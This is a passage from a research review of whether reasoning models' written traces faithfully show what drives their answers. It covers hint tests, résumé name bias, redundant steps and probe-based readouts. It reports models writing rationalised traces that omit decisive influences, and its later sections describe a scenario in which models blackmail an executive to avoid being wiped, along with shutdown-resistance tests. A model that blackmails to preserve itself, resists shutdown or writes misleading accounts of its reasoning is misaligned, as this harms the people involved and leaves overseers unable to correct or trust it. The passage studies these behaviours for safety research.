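The curve usually rose gradually, without a large jump at any one sentence. Suppose h rises from 15% to 90% over 30 sentences. Each sentence then adds 2.5 points on average, which is too little to stand out from the sampling noise. None would reach the 10-point threshold that Du and colleagues use for consequential steps, even though together they changed the most likely answer.

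Part of this result was inevitable, because the experimenters chose traces that end in the hinted answer, and a model given a nearly finished trace will usually give the answer the trace leads to. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also produce a rising curve. The shape of the curve is more informative than the rise itself. If the hint had made the model write plainly bad reasoning, the model without the hint would probably have corrected it, keeping h low until near the end. If one decisive sentence had carried the hint's influence, h would have jumped at that sentence.

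Across all the traces, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Doubts often lead a model to recheck its work, so a model that expresses fewer of them has fewer chances to abandon a wrong answer. A reader can't see this effect in a single trace, because nothing marks where a "Wait" is missing.

### How the steps can matter while the account is incomplete

Suppose a user asks a model whether bats are more closely related to mice or to horses, and adds that a professor thinks the answer is mice. The correct answer is horses. The model writes that bats and mice are both small and furry, that many species of both are active at night, and that people have long compared the two. It concludes that bats are closer to mice. Without the professor's opinion in the prompt, the model would usually have recalled the genetic evidence and answered correctly.

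Every statement before the conclusion is true and makes "mice" a more likely answer. The model may have used these similarities to choose its answer, as the trace suggests. But the trace doesn't show that the hint led the model to recall similarities in appearance instead of the genetic evidence.

Measuring the importance of each step would not reveal the hint's influence either, because the rollouts before and after a step all start from the same prompt, which includes the hint. The experimenter has to change the prompt to find that influence.

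### Nudged reasoning or rationalisation

Macar and colleagues call this pattern "nudged reasoning". They think the model is really reasoning, but the hint slightly biases many of its choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack. On the rival view, the model settles on the hinted answer before it writes anything, then writes the trace to rationalise it. Macar and colleagues grant that their results partly fit this view, since the hint encourages the model to give reasons for the hinted answer.

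The transplant experiment can't distinguish between the two. It measures how the sentences affect a model that hasn't seen the hint, and a good rationalisation might shift such a model's answer just as gradually. Macar and colleagues also point out that hints usually fail to change the answer, over 80% of the time in earlier work. This suggests that models don't simply adopt any hinted answer, but it is weaker evidence about the disputed cases, where the hint did change the answer.

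A more direct test would leave the hint in the prompt and force an answer at each point in the trace. In the bat example, suppose 95% of forced answers are "mice" before the model has written any reasoning. The later remarks about fur and night-time activity would then look like rationalisation. If only 30% are "mice" at first, and this share rises as the remarks accumulate, the remarks probably help to cause the answer.

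There is some evidence that the hint affects the network's internal state early. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers called probes on a model's hidden states. In predicting whether the model would use the hint, probes applied before it had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

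This fits rationalisation but doesn't rule out nudging. A probe could detect that the model is likely to be swayed even if that happens later, through the steps. The comparison may also reflect how little the trace reveals to a monitor rather than how much the model has already decided.

### Names on a résumé

Information in ordinary prompts can act in the same way as an artificial hint like a professor's opinion. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview an applicant for a mid-level IT job. They presented each résumé with four different names, stereotypically Black or White and female or male, and changed nothing else. From a larger set, they chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, with "yes" rates averaging 46%. Traces in such studies almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

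The experimenters grouped similar sentences into clusters and used the method described earlier to estimate how much each cluster changed the chance of an interview. Before clustering, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words so that sentences would not be separated just because the applicants differed. Among the sentences that strongly favoured a "no", those calling the applicant overqualified were some of the most common. Sentences about skills unrelated to the job, such as "They're bilingual in English and Spanish", also often counted against the applicant.

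They then compared the Black female applicant with the White male one, the pair with the largest difference in decisions. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black woman tended to have a more positive effect on the decision. The correlation was 0.25 (p = 0.004), which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between clusters. Still, it suggests that the name changes which considerations the model writes about, and that these change the decision. A reader might see a sensible remark about qualifications in each trace without learning that the model makes it more often for one applicant than the other.

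### What the mediation figure means

To estimate how much of the name's effect goes through the sentences, Macar and colleagues fitted a regression for each résumé. It can be written as

decision = a + c′ × applicant + b₁s₁ + … + b₁₆s₁₆,

where "applicant" is 1 for the Black woman and 0 for the White man, and each s is 1 if the trace contains a sentence from that cluster. Without the sentence terms, the coefficient of "applicant" is the total effect, c. The share that the sentences mediate is usually calculated as (c − c′) / c. If the model interviews one applicant 54% of the time and the other 44%, c is 10 points. If the difference shrinks to 2.25 points between traces with the same clusters, the sentences mediate 77.5% of it.

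That share is the average across the eight résumés, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of them. The paper gives 32 as the number of clusters for each résumé's sentences, but describes 16 mediators, one for each cluster. The correlation's p-value also fits 16 clusters per résumé better than 32.

The experimenters assigned the names, so any systematic difference in the decisions about the applicants, or in the sentences of the traces, is an effect of the name. Because they did not assign the sentences, the regression shows that the name's effect goes along with differences in what the model writes, but not that those differences caused the decision.

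This limitation is serious here. If one cluster consists of sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no", which only state a decision already settled in the earlier text, it could account for most of the name's effect in the regression. The mediated share would then be high even if the model had decided from the name alone.

The average of 77.5% is also fragile, because a share is unstable when the total effect is small. If the name changes the decision by 1 point and the estimated indirect effect is 3 points, the share is 300%. The remaining 22.5% may still pass through the text, since sentences in the same cluster can differ in tone or emphasis. Macar and colleagues use the regression only for an overall estimate and rely on resampling for the effects of particular sentences. A better test of the overall claim would be to cut each trace before its conclusion, attach it to the same résumé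 with the other applicant's name, and see which decision the model reaches.

### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network does many things in parallel, so any short written account has to leave some of them out. A trace might therefore omit a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. They ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a professor's opinion, a metadata tag or black squares that marked the suggested answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the influenced answers had traces that did not mention the hint. They then examined these traces in three other ways.

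The first was to apply other measures of faithfulness. Replacing the trace with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Another measure, FUR, trains a model to forget the content of one step and then checks whether its answer changes when it writes no trace. If forgetting any single step changes the answer, the whole trace counts as faithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the traces counted as faithful in every setting.

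These measures test whether the answer depends on the trace or on what its steps contain, not whether the trace discloses what drove the answer. A trace can therefore pass them and still omit a decisive hint. FUR also applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. In this experiment, those are the cases where the model gives the hinted answer without any written reasoning, as one would expect if the trace were a rationalisation.

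The second test gave the models a larger budget. Zaman and Srivastava partly blame tight token limits for the omissions, but they did not lengthen the traces, because a model may stop early anyway. They sampled 128 traces per question instead. Suppose n of these reach the hinted answer and c of the n mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

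where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models, and barely rose for the other two hints.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the models reason with the hint every time but mention it only sometimes. However, the formula guarantees a rise whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't. If 13 of 100 traces mention it, faithful@k goes from 13% at k = 1 to 91% at k = 16, even though the other 87 traces leave it out. If only one trace in 100 mentions it, the score reaches 16% at k = 16, and if none does, it stays at zero. The difference between the hints could therefore reflect only how often the models mention each one.

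Their judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that it reported a mention in roughly 11% of traces that had none. At that rate, 16 independent traces without a mention would produce at least one false report more than 80% of the time. The flat results for the other hints show that the judge can't have made this many errors for every hint, but it may have for the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first test on traces without any words from the hint, and their findings held.

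The budget test has a practical use. If a model mentions a hint in some of its traces, a monitor could sample the same prompt several times and read all the resulting traces.

### Splitting the hint's effect in two

The third test was a mediation analysis. Unlike the résumé regression, it changes the prompt and the trace directly. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava calculate

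direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace),

where the hinted trace is the one the model wrote with the hint present, without mentioning it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with neither change, 0.20 when only the prompt has the hint, and 0.45 when only the trace changes. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.40. The indirect effect is what the transplant experiment measures once it has moved the whole trace.

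With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata tag, and the indirect effect with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a tag containing the answer encourages rationalisation, while a subtler hint nudges the model through its reasoning.

A positive indirect effect shows that the trace affects the answer, but not that the trace is accurate, since invented reasons can also change a model's answer. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, gave a more troubling result with the metadata tag. Its indirect effect was negative, so the traces it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely. If the model still chose that answer, its choice went against its written reasoning, and it is hard to call such reasoning merely incomplete.

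### The case for the stricter standard

Barez and colleagues want a trace to include every critical cause because people use explanations to predict what a model will do. Someone who read only the trace in the bat example would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the professor's remark. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable amount is still dangerous.

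They also reject the objection that people leave things out of their explanations too. In critical fields, one can check what people say against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a model's trace without checking it. Training can also teach a model to hide its objectives. Researchers may examine a model's activations in ways they could not examine a person's thoughts, so it is more reasonable to ask that the trace match the activations.

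The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues call a trace that omits a shortcut "lossy, not false", but call one that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading.

A trace that omits a cause can fairly be called incomplete if its steps are true and influenced the answer. How much the omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. The sentence about overqualification can help an employer check whether the model misread a résumé. To check whether the model discriminates, the employer has to run the same résumé under different names, because the trace leaves out any influence the name had.

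## Why a step with no measured influence may still have been used

A near-zero score has at least three explanations, and in two of them the model may well have used the step. So the score alone doesn't justify the conclusion Zhao and colleagues draw when they call low-scoring steps decorative, that these steps were only for show. We can illustrate the three explanations with the counting problem from earlier, where the answer is 60.

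- An **idle** step is one that the model does not draw on. After working out 60, a model might add "Problems like this are common in school competitions."
- A **backed-up** step says something that the model can also get elsewhere, from another step, from the question or by redoing a calculation. If we delete "There are 50 even numbers", the model can simply count them again.
- A **predetermined** step is one that the earlier text made almost certain. After "50 + 20 − 10 =" the model writes "60" in nearly every rollout, so the rollouts from before and after that number look the same.

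We test for the last two explanations with different experiments. To find out whether a step is backed up, we alter it together with everything that could replace it. To find out whether it is predetermined, we check how often the model writes it, then make the model continue from a different step. If we only delete a predetermined step and let the model keep writing, it will probably write the same thing again. The table shows what results to expect when only one of the explanations applies to a step.

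| | Resample the step | Alter the step alone | Alter the step and its backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Backed up | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Effect |
| Predetermined | No effect | Effect | Effect |

A step can be both predetermined and backed up, in which case only the last column shows an effect. An experimenter can never prove that a step is unused, because there may be a backup they didn't think to remove.

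### Two steps that state the same result

Suppose that a trace on the counting problem contains the sentence "Ten numbers are in both groups" and, a little later, "So the overlap is 10." The model then has to work out the total. These are invented shares of rollouts that reach 60:

| | Second sentence kept | Second sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence kept | 95% | 95% |
| First sentence removed | 95% | 35% |

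Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so a test of single steps gives both a score of zero. Removing both lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points, even though their individual scores add up to zero.

One way to share the credit is to measure each sentence's effect twice, once with the other sentence present and once with it absent, and take the average. Each sentence then gets (0 + 60) / 2 = 30 points, and the two shares add up to the full 60. The True-Thinking Score takes a similar average, except that it alters all the earlier steps at once.

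In the remaining 35% of rollouts, the model works out the overlap again from the question. This gives it a third backup, which the experimenter can't remove without changing the problem.

Searching for backups by trial and error soon becomes impractical because each combination of sentences would need its own set of rollouts. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

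There is some evidence that real traces contain many backed-up steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that editing a single step rarely changed the answer, and it also measured how far those edits moved the hidden states of later steps. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally moved them further than two milder edits, which were paraphrasing the step and replacing its hidden states with an average from the same step placed in ten other traces. So removing a step's content can affect later computation even when the answer stays the same. This is weak evidence that the model used the content, because the disruption itself could also cause a large movement, and the differences did not single out particular steps.

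*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) provides evidence that some repetitive steps are used, based on deleting several steps together. It scores steps by signals such as how much they repeat nearby text and how much they add to the context. On GSM8K, deleting the steps that made little logical progress lowered accuracy by 5.38%. Merging them with other steps instead recovered much of the loss. The paper suggests that some of these steps connect other parts of the reasoning.

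### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long dealt with the same problem. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a case in which Jane and Julie both poison Bob, and he dies. Under the "but-for" test, the simplest test of causation, Jane caused Bob's death only if he would have lived without her poison. But Julie's poison would still have killed him. Julie fails the test for the same reason, so under this test neither of them caused his death.

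This is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough. According to the paper, an overdetermining cause, in standard usage, contributes to an effect without being necessary for it. The Halpern–Pearl theory of causation handles this case better than the but-for test because, roughly, it also lets us ask whether the death would depend on Jane's poison if Julie had given none. Deleting one sentence from a trace is a but-for test, and deleting it after removing its backup follows the Halpern–Pearl idea.

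Preemption is slightly different, because one cause produces the effect while another is available as a backup. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), a paper on a programming language for causal diagrams, gives an example with a general, a major and a private. Intuitively, the general's order makes the private act. But if the general gave no order, the private would still act on the major's order, so removing the actual cause doesn't change the outcome.

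Both patterns occur inside neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that disabling one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Its examples of preemption include backup heads, attention heads that take over when others stop working. The paper adds that preemption may be easier to discover than overdetermination, because a researcher can disable the components already found and see whether new ones start to matter.

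The model may have combined both sentences about the overlap, or it may have taken the 10 from the second alone and would have used the first only if the second were missing. Deleting either sentence by itself has zero measured effect in both cases.

Changing the number is more informative than deleting the sentence, because it makes the two copies differ. Suppose we change the 10 to a 12 only in the second sentence. A model that takes the number from that sentence will calculate 50 + 20 − 12 = 58. If we change only the first sentence instead, the same model will still answer 60. The result is harder to interpret if the model detects the contradiction and recounts.

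### Steps the model was almost certain to write

Du and colleagues describe a step that is logically necessary but has an advantage of zero. They consider a model that evaluates a Boolean expression, which is a formula built from the values True and False. The model is good enough to reach the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that evaluates one part of the formula is necessary because a different result there could have led to a wrong answer. But the model's chance of success is the same before and after the step.

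Take the expression "(True and False) or (False and True)". The model writes:

1. True and False = False.
2. False and True = False.
3. False or False = False.

Suppose the correct answer is False, the model writes False in step 1 998 times in 1,000, and its final answer always matches what it wrote there. The final answer then depends entirely on step 1. But the probability of a correct answer is 0.998 before step 1 and 1 after the model writes False, so the step has an advantage of only 0.002.

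The formula given earlier recovers this dependence in principle, since dividing the advantage by the probability of writing something else gives 0.002 / 0.002 = 1. But in practice, resampling can hardly measure what happens without a step that the model almost never leaves out. Here, 50 rollouts from before the step would contain no wrong version about 90% of the time, and collecting ten would take about 5,000 rollouts.

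Du and colleagues consider the zero correct because the step adds no new information about where the trace will end. That is right if we want to know where the outcome was determined, since here the formula and the model's skill had determined it before the first step. But the zero does not show whether the model used the written "False" when it reached step 3.

To find out whether the model used the step, we can write "True and False = True" ourselves and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to True, the model used the step. If it stays False, the model may have recalculated that part of the formula, as Gemma presumably did when it ignored most inserted errors on GSM8K. The step would then be both predetermined and backed up.

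Resilience can help identify such steps. If an idea keeps returning after an experimenter removes it, the model may need it even if its advantage is close to zero.

### How early a model can give its answer

The case that many steps are idle rests mainly on evidence that models settle on an answer long before they stop writing. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut correct traces after each step, made the model end its reasoning there, and recorded its answer. If k is the first step after which this forced answer is correct, and the trace has N steps, then

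redundancy = 1 − k / N.

The study used four reasoning models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem. Each step was a paragraph or part of one, because the study also split paragraphs before sentences starting with words like "So" or "Wait". Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of the eight, at least half the traces needed only their first step. Redundancy fell as the problems got harder, but it was still between 46% and 85% on the hardest level of MATH-500.

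Training may partly explain this. Zhai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, no finite expected length is optimal when the reward depends only on the final answer. Such training doesn't reward a language model for stopping once it has the answer.

But k marks only the first step after which the model answers correctly, and the answer can still change after that. A model could answer correctly after step 1, incorrectly after step 3 and correctly again by step 10, and k would still be 1. A value of 1 also doesn't show that the first step helped, because k starts at 1 and the model might have answered correctly from the question alone.

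Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini reading the same partial traces. The measured redundancy of Qwen3-30B's traces on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 31%. They suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Another possibility is that Qwen3 needs little from the text because it can work out the answer itself. Either way, much of the text that Qwen3 could do without was useful to GPT-4o-mini.

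They also separate two easily confused questions: whether a model wrote a step in vain, and whether it still needs the step to reach the answer. Their measure addresses only the second. A model might be able to answer 60 after two steps but, if allowed to finish, take the 60 from a sum it wrote ten steps later. That would be preemption, with the early result as the unused backup.

### Comparing the model's answer with what the trace reveals

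In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. They forced the model to answer early, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which answer, if any, the text so far had reached, and trained probes on the model's hidden states. These probes can draw on all the tokens so far and weight some more than others. Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance.

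The models were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exams, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers were often correct from the start, while Gemini reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together, at least for DeepSeek-R1.

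Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between two slopes: how fast the probe or forced answer improves along the trace, and how fast the text reader improves. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it.

| | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
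| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Reasoning is called performative when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were not. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was performative on the easier questions and almost entirely genuine on the harder ones. GPT-OSS was in between on GPQA-Diamond. Larger model size had a similar effect to lower difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, probes could predict the final answer earlier in larger models, while for a 1.5-billion-parameter model their accuracy began near chance.

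Stopping the model once a probe's confidence was high enough saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. This is stronger evidence than deleting one step, because it removes the rest of the trace, so no later step can make up for a missing one. It shows that the models did not need the removed steps, which fits the idea that many were unused, but the models may still have used them if they had been there.

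Even then, some expressions of doubt were genuine. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the predicted answer. Their results were inconsistent on whether these steps occurred at the same point in the trace as the change.

### Reading an answer from the hidden states

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* covers more models and tasks, with nine open-weight models and seven reasoning benchmarks. It tracks the answer through the trace with a technique called the logit lens. At the end of a normal run, the network rescales its last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final operation to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which shows which token would score highest if the network stopped there.

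The paper records the probability that this readout gives to the correct answer at each step, and counts the model as committed when that probability is above 0.3. It then checks whether the correct answer has already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning benchmark, to 92% for a small DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro.

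The paper's detectors flagged 168,302 mismatches, some of them overlapping. The paper classifies 58.0% of these as confabulated steps, which it describes as plausible reasoning written after the model had already committed to the answer. A step counts as confabulated if the readout and the text disagree and the probability in the readout changes by less than 0.02 during the step.

Taken literally, this criterion does not require commitment, since a step would also qualify if the text had already stated the answer while the readout stayed low throughout. In the subset the paper examined, which had 314 responses and 1,704 qualifying steps, the readout did stay above the threshold. The paper also reports that the model's answer never changed during these steps, and argues that genuine checks would sometimes have changed it.

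That argument is largely circular. A check that made the model change its answer would normally move the readout by more than 0.02, so the detector would not have counted it as a confabulated step. The remaining checks are those that found no error, and a genuine check of a correct answer would look the same.

The readout also may not show what the model has worked out. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum value of an expression. When it wrote down the inequality that gives 16, the readout for the correct answer was 0.00. The readout rose to 1.00 only in the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The paper acknowledges that the lens may be tracking the answer token here rather than knowledge of the solution.

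The ProsQA results raise the opposite doubt. The readout often indicated an answer early in these traces, and the paper concludes that the models settle on the answer well before the text states it. But models that had to answer without a trace scored close to zero, compared with over 94% with one. A model that had settled on the answer before writing should have been able to give it without a trace. So either the first few steps are essential, or the readout rises for some other reason, perhaps because the answer begins with a name that is likely to come up anyway.

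### Replacing the flagged steps

These steps are defined by the readout, so the readout can't confirm that they are idle. The replacement test described earlier provides independent evidence because it measures the accuracy of the answers. Across 1,733 responses, replacing a flagged step changed accuracy by −0.002 (p = 0.78), about a tenth of the effect of replacing a neighbouring or random step.

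An average near zero can include real effects in both directions. Replacing a flagged step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, but raised it by 9.7 points on a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them. The p-value of 0.78 means only that the data are compatible with no average effect. Judging from the reported figures, they are also compatible with an average loss of about 1.5 points.

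The test does not rule out backups either, because it replaces only one step per response. If a trace on the object-tracking task contains three sentences stating that Alice now has the red ball, replacing any one of them will probably make no difference, even if the model relies on the information. Replacing all the flagged steps in a trace at once would be a better test. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps together, the model kept most of its accuracy, so many steps seem to be dispensable as a group.

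Another experiment in the paper cut traces at a flagged step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. This isn't strong evidence that nothing important came later, because the cut was made at the flagged step in each response where the readout gave the correct answer its highest probability, so higher accuracy was likely there. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, the gain was only 2.8 points.

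That smaller gain also varied by task. It was about 8 points on two BBH tasks (logical deduction and object tracking) and close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The paper suggests that late steps are padding when the answer is clear early, but that some still do useful calculation on harder problems. Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast between easy and hard questions using a different method.

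### When a cue removes the important steps

Du and colleagues tested what happens to the importance of steps when the prompt favours an answer. They used 100 posts from Scruples, a collection of stories whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, and chose posts where the community most clearly thought the writer was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, judged each post once without a cue and once with a cue saying that an expert thinks the writer is not in the wrong.

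The cue raised the number of posts on which the model sided with the author from 37 to 95. Du and colleagues then looked for consequential steps in the responses, using the same method as on the mathematical problems.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a consequential step | 58% | 15% |
| Share of all steps that were consequential | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Average number of steps | 18.9 | 16.4 |

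The drop appeared both on the 58 posts where the cue changed the answer and on the 37 where the model sided with the author even without the cue. On those 37, the model's reasoning often contained a turning point without the cue but usually had none with it, although the answer was the same. On the five posts where the model resisted the cue, the steps looked about equally important in both conditions, but that is too few cases to support a conclusion.

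The scores fell because the cue had already made the final answer likely, so each step could raise its probability only slightly. If 95% of rollouts already lead to the final answer before a step, the step can't raise that share by more than 5 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. In one example, the chance of siding with the author was close to 100% from the start, yet the model's typical response still included about 16 sentences of deliberation, weighing the author's intentions against the harm done.

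In that example, the model cited the expert's opinion as a reason for its answer. The sentence that did so had almost no advantage because the cue in the prompt had already taken effect. Pruning by importance would therefore remove an honest admission here.

A flat curve like this indicates that the outcome was settled, but it doesn't show whether the model rationalised the expert's view or was nudged towards it in nearly every rollout.

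The curve also doesn't show which factor settled the outcome. In this experiment, we know it was largely the cue because Du and colleagues ran the same posts without it. If we had only the second prompt, we would see a trace without important steps, which an easy question would also produce.

Suppose that nearly all rollouts on the ticket problem end in 12 from the start. The model may find the arithmetic easy, remember the answer from its training data, or follow a friend's remark in the prompt that the total is 12. Every step scores close to zero in all three cases, so we have to change the prompt to tell them apart. If we raise the price of the pack from 20 to 30 pounds, a model that calculates will answer 18. If the model still answers 12, we can delete the friend's remark and ask again. An answer of 18 would then suggest that the model had been following the remark, while another 12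 would suggest that it remembered the answer.

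## Whether a step's wording shows how much it matters

Several experiments have compared the measured importance of steps with what their wording suggests, and the two often disagree. A reader who looks for the sentence where the model gives its reason or finds the solution, and assumes that this sentence decided the outcome, may therefore be wrong. Reading the trace is still much easier than using the measures described so far, which all need extra runs of the model, often thousands.

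### A stated motive for blackmail

A statement of motive seems to need little interpretation. In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, that only an executive called Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. In some responses the model threatens to expose the affair, and the traces of those responses contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

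For each of four reasoning models, the experimenters took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage over Kyle, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

Survival sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models. Their content stopped coming back after about 1 to 4 rounds of resampling. Removing it completely had a very small effect, 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points if there were two about equally likely outcomes. Removing the content of sentences that state a plan had a larger effect.

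This contrast appears only with counterfactual++ importance, which may give plans higher scores for a trivial reason. A model that never writes anything like "threaten to expose Kyle's affair" will probably not send the threat, though it can easily send one without ever writing that it wants to survive.

The scores for survival sentences are also surprisingly low, well below the roughly 0.01 nats that sampling noise alone can produce with 100 rollouts on each side. This could be because of how the experimenters pooled or smoothed the counts, or because nearly all rollouts near these sentences ended the same way. Inserting extra survival sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, but there may have been little room for an increase in traces that were already likely to end in blackmail.

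### From the sentence to the motive

The motive to survive might have had an effect even if the sentences about it had none. Deleting a sentence about survival removes the motive only if the model has no other source for it, and here it has at least two others.

One is the prompt, which announces the wipe and tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals".

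The other is the plan. In one of the planning sentences that Macar and colleagues give as examples, the model threatens to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels the wipe". Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves this plan and its purpose in place, so the survival sentence may be what the previous section called a backed-up step.

Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs, because they did not look inside the models. They still consider it suggestive, since a model reasoning about a complex situation often has to write down its goals to work with them. That argument is convincing for long calculations, but a model doesn't need a long calculation to want to avoid being wiped, and the prompt already states the threat. The abstract of their conference version says only that the sentences are "not a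 meaningful driver of blackmail", which the data support better than any claim about the motive.

The opposite mistake is to infer a motive from the wording alone. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a judge model to decide whether an AI's final decision is "driven by a self-preservation instinct". But the scoring rule requires only that the decision contain an action or statement that serves to keep the model running, so a model that stays on just to finish a user's task would also count.

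### Changing the situation instead of the sentence

Researchers can test a motive more directly by changing the circumstances that would produce it. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, does this for shutdown resistance. A model works through a series of maths problems until a message warns that requesting the next one will shut the machine down. The model counts as complying only if it requests the next problem immediately. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 attempts under each set of instructions.

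| Instructions about shutdown | Complied |
|---|---|
| None in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last two sets of instructions. If a drive to survive had caused the resistance, the threat of a wipe should have brought some of it back.

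The researchers got their hypothesis from reading the traces. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. When the researchers changed the instructions to remove that reason, the resistance stopped. The stated reason was a good guide to Gemini's behavior in this case, but the researchers needed an experiment to show this.

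Google DeepMind does not rule out a weak preference for survival. A commenter on the post objects that a model might recognise that staying on would help with its task but still follow a clear instruction to the contrary. The models may also have recognised that the shutdown wasn't real. In 33% of the non-compliant attempts without advance instructions, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

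These results depend heavily on wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, that resistance varied with how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt. A similar test of the blackmail scenario would keep Kyle's affair in the emails but remove the planned wipe. If the blackmail stopped, the threat of the wipe had been causing it, whatever reasoning about survival appeared in the traces.

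### Sentences that look unimportant

Some influential sentences look like filler. In the résumé experiment described earlier, Macar and colleagues list the groups of sentences that most affected Qwen3-8B's decision whether to interview an applicant. Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" seem only to restate the task, but they raised the chance of an interview for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences remind the model that it is deciding on an interview, not a job offer, so its standards can be lower.

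Similarly worded sentences also had opposite measured effects. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 points for one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four others. These differences may be noise, because the experimenters resampled only once from each sentence, which gives the average over a group of 1,000 sentences a standard error of about 2 points. The evidence for sentences about whether to interview is more convincing because their effect had the same sign every time.

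### Asking people to find the link

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school-level maths problems and deleted one sentence at a time. They counted a chosen later sentence as depending on the deleted one if the model then wrote something with a different meaning in its place. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions, picking which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on.

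Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored above 48%. Their accuracy was 38% on R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same option, that option was correct 40% of the time.

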